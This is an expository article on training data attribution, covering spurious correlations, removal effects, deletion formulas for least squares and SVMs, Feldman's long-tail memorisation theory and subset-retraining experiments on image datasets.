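# Which training examples drive generalisation

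## What it means for a training example to drive generalisation

In machine learning, a programmer fits a model to a set of examples instead of writing out the rules of a task. Generalisation is the model's behaviour on inputs outside that training set. It depends on both the examples and the learning algorithm, meaning everything that turns a training set into a model: the architecture (the form of the model), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights), the objective the optimiser minimises, and the settings of all three. Researchers in the field of training data attribution try to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

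Suppose every cow in a set of animal photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. One model trained on these photographs recognises cows by their outline, and another by the green background. Both label every training photograph correctly. They also have the same in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new data from the source of the training set, because the cows there stand on grass too. But they differ in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, meaning accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training set, because only the first model recognises a cow on a beach. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but fails elsewhere.

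The two models are hypothetical, but real classifiers fail in the same way. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one at the seaside, its top five labels were all about water, beach and the absence of people. To measure the problem, they trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at ten locations in the American Southwest. The classifier mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine others. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations.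 Background scenery may therefore be only part of the problem, and the experiment does not show which training pictures were responsible.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source, so that the training data do not determine a single solution. They retrained models after changing only something arbitrary, such as the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, like initial weights and data order), and compared the results on inputs designed to probe a particular requirement. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, models that did about equally well on held-out data performed differently on these inputs.

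Sometimes the training data do single out a bad solution based on a spurious correlation. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried a doctor's judgement that the rest of the image might not contain, so ignoring it would have reduced accuracy. In the cow example, the data leave the choice of solution open, and a few more photographs might settle it.

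Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, built a grammatical version of the cow problem in which they could control every sentence. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit all the training questions: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and only the main-verb rule gives correct English. Some training sets also included statements that the model only had to copy. When the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, the models strongly favoured the main-verb rule. When the clauses all came at the end, or there was nothing to copy, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned that rule. In-distribution accuracy was 100% throughout. The copied statements therefore determined how the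 models formed questions, though the experiment shows this only for a class of sentences and not for any single one.

### Inductive bias before and after the data

When several solutions fit the training data about equally well, the learner's inductive bias is its preference among them. Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and Desjardins quote and then broaden, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) defines the term more strictly, requiring the preference to be "independent of the observed data". A standard instance is a penalty on the size of a model's weights that favours solutions with few active features. Under this stricter definition, training examples cannot change an inductive bias, because it is fixed before the learner sees any of them.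 Researchers also use the term more loosely. D'Amour and colleagues write of the inductive biases that a trained model encodes, meaning how it generalises, for example by shape or by background. Training examples do affect inductive bias in this looser sense.

One way training examples drive generalisation is by selecting, within a training run, among the solutions that the learner allows. A photograph of a cow on sand contradicts a rule that identifies cows by background alone, so a learner that prefers backgrounds has to give up the rule or memorise an exception. The number of such photographs needed to make it give up the rule depends on how strong the preference is. *Technical Note*, a paper on bias and the stability of learners, uses this to measure bias, because a learner with a strong preference for one concept will adopt a rival only when the rival is substantially more accurate.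 *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues from Bayesian statistics that a simpler solution can prevail over a more accurate one while examples are few.

Earlier training examples can also act as an inductive bias, in nearly the strict sense, on how a model learns from later ones. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the model already has preferences from the pretraining examples when it begins learning from the fine-tuning data.

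*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses how pretraining affects fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks, toy models in which each input feature has its own weights and never mixes with the rest. Many settings of the coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and the paper proves that training ends at the one with the smallest total penalty. Each feature's penalty grows with the size of its coefficient, but is lower if pretraining gave that feature a larger coefficient. The fine-tuned model therefore relies on features that the pretraining examples made useful, as far as the new data allow. But the pretraining term in the formula has a factor that depends on the initial weights. If the first layer starts out small enough relative to the second, this term drops out and the fine-tuned solution doesn't depend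 on the pretraining data.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that shows both mechanisms. They invented a shipping world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trade runs, either by a charter of fairness rules or by the lowest price. They trained a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other, a stage called midtraining because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 worked assignments in which charter and price picked the same crew, the counterpart of cows on grass. The earlier documents determined which rule the model took from these ambiguous examples. On test cases where the two rules conflict, the model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the model trained on price documents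 chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and price choices fell from 92% to 46% in the other. Most conditions had a single seed and the task is artificial, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the sensitivity to a small share of examples recurred across model sizes and amounts of midtraining. By the standard in *Technical Note*, the preference that 190 million tokens instilled was weak.

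### The removal effect

Crediting a behaviour to certain examples means comparing the model with the one that the same training would have produced without them. Let S be the training set, R the examples in question, A the learning algorithm, and f some measurement of the finished model, such as its accuracy on cows on beaches. The removal effect of R is

f(A(S)) − f(A(S without R)),

averaged over seeds. If f is an accuracy, a positive value means that the examples raised it. (Some papers subtract in the other order, or measure loss, which falls as a model improves, so the sign needs checking each time.) When R holds a single example, this is the leave-one-out effect. When f is the result for a single test example, researchers speak of the influence of the training example on the test example, though they use the same word for the effect of a small change in the example's weight.

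The average is needed because A(S) varies between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that the training set determines. The average captures only part of how that distribution can change. In the paper's small curve-fitting task, deleting one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while deleting another shifted it modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. The second point would look minor in a list of mean effects, even though it strongly affects how far one can trust any single run.

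A leave-one-out effect can also be close to zero for an example that matters. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a cow on a beach. Deleting one may change little because the other remains, but the background rule may return if both are deleted. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the general point that leaving out one example removes only the information unique to it. Measuring the effect of a group requires removing the whole group, because adding up scores for single examples doesn't solve this problem. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that picking the highest-scoring examples one by one ignores their interactions and over-counts near-duplicates.

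*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing an example from reweighting or replacing it, and warns that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. The effect of reweighting is a derivative, the rate at which f changes as the example counts very slightly more or less in training. This derivative is the slope at full weight, whereas deletion reduces the weight to zero. If f does not change linearly between those weights, the two measures can differ even in sign. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) advises deciding which quantity to estimate before choosing a method, since influence calculations can in practice track something other than the result of retraining without an example.

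With replacement, other data take the example's place, so the measured effect depends as much on the new data as on the example removed. Baines and colleagues used replacement in their 2% experiment. Deleting the 164 conflicting cases from the altered set would leave 8,028 ambiguous ones, which is close to the original fine-tuning set but not identical, and nobody trained a model on that smaller set. The difference is probably harmless in this case, but it would matter if the new data made up half the set.

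### What a removal experiment has to control

The amount of training is the easiest factor to overlook. Most training runs last a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, so a smaller training set also means fewer gradient steps, the small adjustments that improve the weights. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on an attribution method of that name, ranked 232,585 blocks of training text by their estimated influence on each of ten test passages. For each passage, it then retrained a small language model without the top quarter. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 13.1 on average. The shorter training could explain part of that rise. But removing the bottom quarter instead lowered perplexity by 4.2 with the same number of steps, so training length cannot account for the difference between the two results.

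After removing examples, one can keep the number of training steps fixed, as Qin and colleagues did at 300,000, but the model then sees each remaining example more often. In a second grammar task, they also kept the total number of sentences constant and varied only the proportions of each type. This avoids the extra repetition, but it replaces the removed examples with others.

Deleting 500 photographs of cows also makes cows rarer in the training set, and that alone may make the model answer "cow" less often everywhere, including on beach photographs. The usual safeguard is a matched random control, in which the experimenter removes a randomly chosen set of the same size in a separate training run. If both sets have the same number of examples from each class, comparing the runs cancels the effects of the smaller dataset and the shift in class balance, and only the remaining difference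 is evidence about the particular examples.

When the intervention adds text, the equivalent control is a model trained on the same amount of other text. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), one model trained on an equal mix of animal welfare documents and ordinary web text, and its control trained on web text alone. Both got about 27 million tokens, so only the content differed.

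Seeds matter most when the removed set is small, because variation between runs can hide the effect of one example. The leave-one-out experiment in *LoRIF* used 2,550 training runs to account for this variation. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all 1,024 text sequences and 50 models that each lacked one sequence. Within a seed, every run had the same initial weights, data order and minibatches (the small groups of examples behind each gradient step). Deleting a sequence reduced its minibatch from eight members to seven and changed nothing else.

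Even when an example's removal is perfectly controlled, the measured effect depends on the learning algorithm, the rest of the training set and the chosen test as well as on the example. Baines and colleagues taught another model the ambiguous dispatching task by two methods. With worked answers to imitate, charter documents from midtraining gave a 34% uplift in charter-following over a control. With reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens the attempted answers that earn a reward, the difference was 8%. The near-identical beach photographs show the dependence on the rest of the training set. Matlin and colleagues add that the usefulness of a text changes during training: text that helped to form an ability can become redundant, and text that was useless early on can become useful once the model has learned its prerequisites.

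The choice of test can matter as much as either. The 164 examples in the 2% change cut charter choices by 77 percentage points when the charter-trained model of Baines and colleagues assigned crews. But the model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

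## What theory says about the effect of a single example

Measuring the effect of removing a training example normally requires retraining, often with many random seeds. Least-squares regression is an exception because its solution has a formula and the fit involves no random choices. Algebra therefore gives the exact effect of deleting any example and shows what that effect depends on.

### Deleting a point from a least-squares fit

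Least-squares regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, using the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training set. Let the rows of a matrix X hold the training inputs, and let the vector y hold the numbers to predict. The best coefficients b solve XᵀXb = Xᵀy. Deleting example i, with input xᵢ and target yᵢ, takes xᵢxᵢᵀ out of XᵀX and xᵢyᵢ out of Xᵀy. Write b₋ᵢ for the coefficients after the deletion. Subtracting the new equation from the old one gives

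b − b₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀb₋ᵢ).

The last bracket is the error on example i of a model trained on all the other examples. If that model predicts example i perfectly, adding the example to the training set doesn't change the coefficients, however unusual the example looks.

That error seems to require a second fit, but the leverage hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ makes one unnecessary. Multiplying both sides by xᵢᵀ shows that eᵢ, the original model's error on example i, equals (1 − hᵢ) times the error in the bracket. Hence

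b − b₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

and everything on the right comes from the original fit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, explains it as a measure of whether an example's inputs are an outlier among the rest. It is also the amount by which the prediction for example i moves when yᵢ moves by one unit.

The most influential training example can have the smallest error, so looking for influential examples among the badly fitted ones can pick the wrong points. For example, a linear model with one feature and no intercept can be fitted by least squares to four examples with x = (1, 1, 1, 5) and y = (1, 1, 1, 10). XᵀX is 28 and Xᵀy is 53, so the slope is 53/28, or 1.893. Deleting the last example changes the slope to exactly 1, while deleting any one of the others moves it by only 0.03. Yet the last example has the smallest training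 error, 0.54 against 0.89 for each of the others. Its leverage is 25/28, so the fitted line passes close to it almost regardless of its target. The line fitted without it misses its target by 5.

Leaving out the division by 1 − hᵢ gives the first-order estimate, which extrapolates from the effect of slightly reweighting an example to the effect of deleting it. For the last point this estimate is 0.096, while the true change is 0.893. The slope changes little at first: it is still 1.81 when the point has half its weight, and 1.45 when it has a tenth. Just over half of the total change comes from removing that final tenth. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out that the first-order estimate is too small by the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ), which differs between examples. The estimate can therefore misrank examples as well as understate their effects, and they prove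 that for some datasets the top-ranked example is not the one whose deletion has the largest effect. Influence functions for neural networks use the same first-order approach.

The effect on a prediction also depends on where the test point lies. In the example, deleting the last point changes the prediction at x = 1 by 0.9 and the prediction at x = 20 by 17.9. With several features, the direction of the test point matters too. Suppose one feature records the presence of sand, and it is zero in every training example except one. That example alone determines the coefficient for sand. Its leverage is 1 and its error is 0, so the deletion formula gives 0/0, and the remaining data would not determine the coefficient. Deleting the example changes no prediction for inputs without sand, which might be the whole in-distribution test set. For inputs with sand, the prediction would then depend on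 the learner's inductive bias. Deleting one example can therefore have a large effect on OOD accuracy without changing in-distribution accuracy.

Duplicating the point at x = 5 changes the slope to 1.943. The table compares deletions from the training sets with and without the duplicate. A positive change means the deleted points had raised the slope.

| Training set | Points deleted | Slope before | Slope after | True change | First-order estimate |
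|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | One at x = 1 | 1.893 | 1.926 | −0.033 | −0.032 |
| Original four | The one at x = 5 | 1.893 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.096 |
| With the duplicate | One copy at x = 5 | 1.943 | 1.893 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| With the duplicate | Both copies at x = 5 | 1.943 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.053 |

Deleting one copy has little effect while the other remains. The two leave-one-out effects add up to 0.10, about a ninth of the effect of deleting both copies. Hu and colleagues prove that deleting all c identical copies, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. This ratio is 18.7 here and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c.

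A group of examples can also have less effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. Hu and colleagues construct cases in which deleting either of two examples raises a prediction, but deleting both raises it less than deleting only the one with the larger effect. They partly remedy this by recalculating all the scores after every deletion. This works well in the table's example, because deleting the first copy raises the second's score from 0.05 to 0.89.

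### Examples whose deletion changes nothing

In least squares, even a well-fitted point usually has some effect, because the squared error keeps growing with any distance from the line. The support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes, behaves differently. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and leaving out the offset for simplicity, it finds the weights w that minimise

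½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ),

where C sets the price of violating the margin. An example on the correct side and beyond the margin contributes zero to the sum, and would still contribute zero if w changed slightly. At the minimum, w equals Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the multiplier αᵢ is zero for all such examples. The ones with a positive multiplier are the support vectors.

If an example's multiplier is zero, the same w still satisfies the conditions for a minimum after the example is deleted. The objective is strictly convex, so the minimum is unique and retraining returns exactly the same classifier. Predictions therefore don't change on any test input, in-distribution or not. The same is true if all the non-support vectors are deleted together.

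An example that has no effect when deleted from the full training set can still matter when other examples are missing. If one class has points at −5 and −1 on a line and the other has points at 1 and 5, a maximum-margin classifier puts the boundary at 0, halfway between −1 and 1. Deleting the point at 5 doesn't move the boundary, because the point at 1 is closer to the other class. But if the point at 1 is deleted first, the boundary moves to 2 and the point at 5 becomes a support vector.

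### Average sensitivity and the generalisation gap

Neural networks have no comparable deletion formula. One exact result does hold for any learning algorithm, although only on average. It concerns the generalisation gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with example zᵢ replaced by a fresh one from the same source. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, proves that the expected gap equals the algorithm's average sensitivity to such a replacement. In an equivalent form that *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives,

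E[test loss − training loss] = E[(1/n) Σᵢ (loss(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − loss(A(S), zᵢ))].

The right-hand side is the average rise in the loss on a training example when another example replaces that example in the training set. The equation holds because the model A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) has not trained on zᵢ. This makes zᵢ an ordinary test example for that model, so the first loss averages to the test loss. The second loss averages to the training loss by definition.

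The identity describes the effect of an example on itself. For classifiers, the deletion version of this quantity is called the memorisation score. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines it as the probability that the model gives an example its training label when the example is in the training set, minus that probability when it is not. The average score equals the expected gap between test and training error, apart from a small correction because the model trained without the example has only n − 1 training examples. A classifier with 100% accuracy on its training set and 75% on new data thus has an average memorisation score of about 0.25. The identity gives only this average, which is the same whether a quarter of the examples score 1 and the rest 0, or every example scores 0.25.

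For some algorithms, theory limits how much any single example can affect the result. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* proves that if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ, and its gradient never exceeds L, then replacing one of n training examples changes the loss on any example by at most 4L²/(μn). This result generally doesn't cover large networks, because their losses aren't convex. Feldman adds that an algorithm that fits every training label, as many networks nearly do, has no useful worst-case guarantee of this kind, though its average sensitivity to a single example may still be low.

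The identity doesn't cover OOD accuracy, because its proof requires training and test examples from the same source. A learner that always returns the background rule for cows and one that always returns the outline rule both have an expected gap of exactly zero, since replacing a training photograph changes neither model. Yet the two models classify every cow on a beach differently. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues more generally that stability favours no particular form of hypothesis. Low sensitivity doesn't imply good in-distribution accuracy either, because a model that always answers "cow", regardless of the training data, also has no gap.

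### The long-tail theory

Feldman argues that an algorithm must memorise to reach the best accuracy on many natural datasets, even though a high average memorisation score means a large gap between training and test accuracy.

The theory treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, seen in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequencies in advance, and for many subpopulations it cannot infer the label from the rest of the data.

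In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations then appear exactly once. Such a singleton may come from a group so rare that it will hardly occur again. It may also come from a group with a frequency of about 1/n, and groups of that size can together make up a good part of the test data. One example is too little to tell which is the case. In the simplest version of the model, where each subpopulation is a single point, Feldman proves that

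expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong.

The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging α with these probabilities as weights gives

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where the expectations run over the possible frequencies. A model that gets a singleton wrong also gets the rest of its subpopulation wrong, and τ₁ is the average price.

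Feldman considers n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, the only examples from their subpopulation, and each one the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a model that did no better than chance on the singletons would have an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%. One singleton accounts for about 0.001 percentage points. No realistic leave-one-out experiment could detect an effect that small in overall accuracy, even if the example determined every prediction for its subpopulation.

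Many of the memorised examples are almost useless. In another of Feldman's distributions, half the data come from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n and half from far more numerous subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n². A large training set contains about 0.18n singletons from the more frequent subpopulations and 0.5n from the rarer ones. Memorising the rarer ones gains next to nothing, so an algorithm given the frequencies could skip nearly three quarters of the singletons with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it has to memorise them all to benefit from the remaining quarter. A high memorisation score is therefore weak evidence that an example helps with anything else.

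The result depends on having enough subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proves that without these subpopulations, ignoring singletons adds negligible generalisation error, even when there are many singletons.

#### What the theory assumes

Feldman's argument requires that fitting an example also affect predictions on related inputs. Otherwise, one could change a model's answers on the exact training inputs, and nowhere else, with practically no effect on test accuracy. Feldman therefore assumes that the prediction for a training example is coupled to the predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. The test accuracy lost by failing to fit the example is proportional to the strength of the coupling. This coupling exists in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training example, if subpopulations form well-separated clusters. Feldman also proves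 it for linear classifiers with a wide margin when there are far more dimensions than examples and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated. For deep networks, the evidence is their resemblance to these methods and the results of experiments, including one in which Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang retrained models on random subsets of image datasets.

Under the theory, the best policy is to memorise a singleton's label if it is more likely to be right than any alternative, even though this means memorising some wrong labels. But when a mislabelled example comes from a well-represented subpopulation, its neighbours reveal the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also warns that memorisation can lower accuracy when label noise is high.

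Memorisation also benefits some groups more than others. Feldman compares two problems with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations each, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Capping every memorisation score at one half lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on the larger dataset and 3.5 on the smaller. If a model were trained on both together, the same cap would lower accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger.

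All these figures concern in-distribution accuracy. The same reasoning suggests why rare examples could matter more under a distribution shift. If a subpopulation that appeared once in training made up 1% of the test data, its only training example could add a full percentage point of accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) analyses a different shift, in which test inputs combine familiar features in new ways. Its linear model is trained on simulated data with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, and many rare features appear only once. The model fits the training data almost perfectly, and its loss is low on both the new combinations and in-distribution data. However, recombination is unusually easy in a linear model because the contributions of features add up.

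#### Later replies

Feldman's theory is about memorising labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) construct tasks in which every near-optimal algorithm must store almost all the information in many singletons, including details irrelevant to the task. An algorithm with only one example of a group cannot determine which details are relevant, so it has to keep them all. The proofs assume independent subpopulations. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant simplification for images or language, but they don't think the conclusion depends on it. The 2025 survey expresses more doubt that such results extend to typical datasets.

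More examples from the same group reduce the need to memorise. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study the task of recognising members of a cluster from n examples, each with d dimensions. When the cluster is a Gaussian cloud, any reasonably accurate model must retain on the order of d/n bits about its particular training examples, beyond what it learns about the cluster itself. For the kind of cluster that Brown and colleagues used, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/2²ⁿ. A second or third example shows which details vary and are therefore irrelevant. The duplicate in the regression example also made each single example less important, but here the additional examples are new and add information.

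*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) doesn't refute the long-tail theory, although it concludes that memorisation isn't necessary for good generalisation. It proves that for every learning algorithm there is another that doesn't memorise and has a comparable generalisation error, defined as the gap between test and training loss. Feldman's claim is about accuracy, and a model can have a small gap but poor accuracy, as the model that always answers "cow" does. The paper was also responding to a different set of results, which concern convex optimisation problems and define memorisation by how well an observer could tell training examples from fresh ones.

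### Two solutions competing for the same data

In the long-tail theory, an example mostly affects a model's performance on the example's own subpopulation. The theory doesn't explain how a few examples can change the rule that a model applies everywhere, as the 164 conflicting assignments did for Baines and colleagues' dispatcher. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's framework for the Bayesian analysis of models such as neural networks, offers an explanation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to compare a simple solution u with a complex solution v that fits the data better.

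Bayesian inference doesn't select one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a posterior probability, which combines a prior with the fit to the data. The total for a solution depends on how well it fits and also on how many nearby settings fit about as well. A simple solution sits in a broad basin of such settings and a complex one in a narrow basin. The theory measures this with the local learning coefficient λ, which is lower for simpler solutions. Let l(u) and l(v) be the average losses over n training examples, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer. For large n, the logarithm of the posterior odds of u against v is approximately

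n(l(v) − l(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n.

A positive value favours u. The first term sums the difference between the two losses over the training examples, so an example affects it only if u and v have different losses on that example. Every example also adds one to n in the second term, but log n grows slowly, so a single example has little effect there.

Suppose u recognises cows by background, v recognises them by outline, and λ(v) exceeds λ(u) by 10. The training set has 1,000 photographs. In 980 of them the background rule gives the right answer, and the two solutions have equal losses. The other 20 show cows on beaches, and on each of these u's loss is 4 nats higher than v's. (A nat is a unit of natural logarithm. If v gives the right answer a probability close to 1, a loss 4 nats higher means that u gives it a probability of about 2%.) Simplicity gives u an advantage of 10 × log 1,000,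 or 69 nats, while the beach photographs give v an advantage of 20 × 4, or 80 nats. Overall, v is favoured by about 11 nats, or odds of about 55,000 to 1.

Deleting 5 of the 20 beach photographs reduces the group's contribution to 60 nats. The solution u then leads by about 9 nats, or odds of roughly 8,000 to 1. Removing half a per cent of the training set therefore changes whether the model recognises cows by outline or by background. Deleting only one beach photograph would have left v ahead by 7 nats, or 1,000 to 1, so a leave-one-out experiment would show almost no effect for any of the 20. A matched random control would also show little effect, because five photographs drawn at random from the thousand include, on average, only 0.1 beach photographs.

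The arithmetic treats both solutions and their complexities as fixed, although deleting data would change them slightly. It also ignores smaller terms in the approximation, of order log log n, which could add or subtract a few nats. The theory can therefore show that a switch is possible and which examples would drive it, but the exact number of deletions needed is unreliable.

A larger reservation is that this theory describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, that path need not end at the settings with the highest posterior probability. Their main evidence that the theory still applies is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in their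 input. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. A posterior would also shift from simple to complex as n grew, so training steps seem to play a role similar to the number of examples. The experiment supports the trade-off between simplicity and fit in one artificial setting, but it did not test what happens when someone deletes the examples that discriminate between two solutions.

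## Retraining many models on random subsets

Deep networks have no formula for the effect of deleting a training example, so Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot looked for this effect by retraining (*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, 2019). They trained many networks to 100% training accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, leaving one training image out each time. They found no statistically significant difference in the predictions for individual test images.

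Some MNIST training images do have an effect, but detecting it takes far more runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found 35 pairs in which a training image clearly changed how often networks classified a test image correctly. They also calculated how many runs it would take to find such pairs by deleting one example at a time. Results vary with the seed, so influence here is the difference between two probabilities of a correct answer. Estimating a probability with a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. For σ = 0.1, that means about 100 runs without each example, or 5 million runs for a training set of 50,000. Even that error is large compared with the effects they found, most of which were between 0.15 and 0.4.

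*f-INE* (2025) found the same noise. The influence score of a single training example changed greatly when only the order of the training data changed.

### Sharing the runs among all examples

Feldman and Zhang used every run to estimate the influence of every training example. They drew a random 70% of the training set, trained a network on it, and recorded which training and test images it classified correctly. They repeated this 4,000 times each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 times for ImageNet (about 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Each training image was in about 70% of the subsets. Its influence on a test image is the share of networks trained with it that classified the test image correctly, minus the share of networks trained without it that did. Its memorisation score is the same difference calculated for the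 training image itself.

Suppose that 1,400 of 2,000 runs included a certain photograph of a cow, and that 80% of those networks recognised a cow in the test set. Of the 600 networks trained without the photograph, 62% recognised it. The estimated influence is 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18, with a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20/1,400 + 0.62 × 0.38/600) ≈ 0.02.

A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.14 to 0.22. The other training images also vary between runs, but at random, so on average they don't favour either group. Most of the error comes from the 600 runs without the photograph. Smaller subsets would make the two groups more equal in size, but the networks would then be less like one trained on the full set. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise.

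The result is the average effect of adding an example to a random training set of 70% of the original size. This can differ from the leave-one-out effect when examples can replace each other, like the near-identical beach photographs. If either photograph is enough for a network to recognise a certain test cow, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But the other photograph is missing from 30% of the random subsets, so each has an influence of about 0.3. With three such photographs, the other two are both missing from only 9% of the subsets, so each has an influence of about 0.09.

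### Memorised examples and the test images they affect

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Feldman and Zhang suggest that removing a random set does less damage because most of its images are easy and add nothing to accuracy. The comparison used five runs per condition, and the random set was not matched by class. The high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, so the 3.4-point drop is the net effect of removing useful and useless examples together.

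Feldman's long-tail theory makes a more specific prediction, that some memorised examples should each greatly improve accuracy on a few similar test images. To look for such examples, Feldman and Zhang selected pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one influential training image |
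|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Chance alone would almost never produce such a pair. With 4,000 runs the standard error is at most 0.017, so the estimate for a training image with no effect would have to be off by nearly nine standard errors to reach 0.15. Noise does matter for pairs close to the threshold. Two separate batches of 2,000 runs on CIFAR-100 gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each batch also appeared in the other.

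Most of the test images in the table depend on a single training image, as the theory predicts for the only representative of a rare subpopulation. But the threshold contributes to this pattern. Three fully interchangeable photographs would score 0.09 each, so none would meet the threshold, no matter how much the test image depended on the group.

For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang checked the estimates by deleting every training image in the selected pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and training 100 new networks. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The other 9,112 test images account for the remaining 0.16 points, so the deleted images did very little for the rest of the test set. This is stronger evidence than the ImageNet comparison, because the estimates predicted both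 that accuracy would fall and on which test images.

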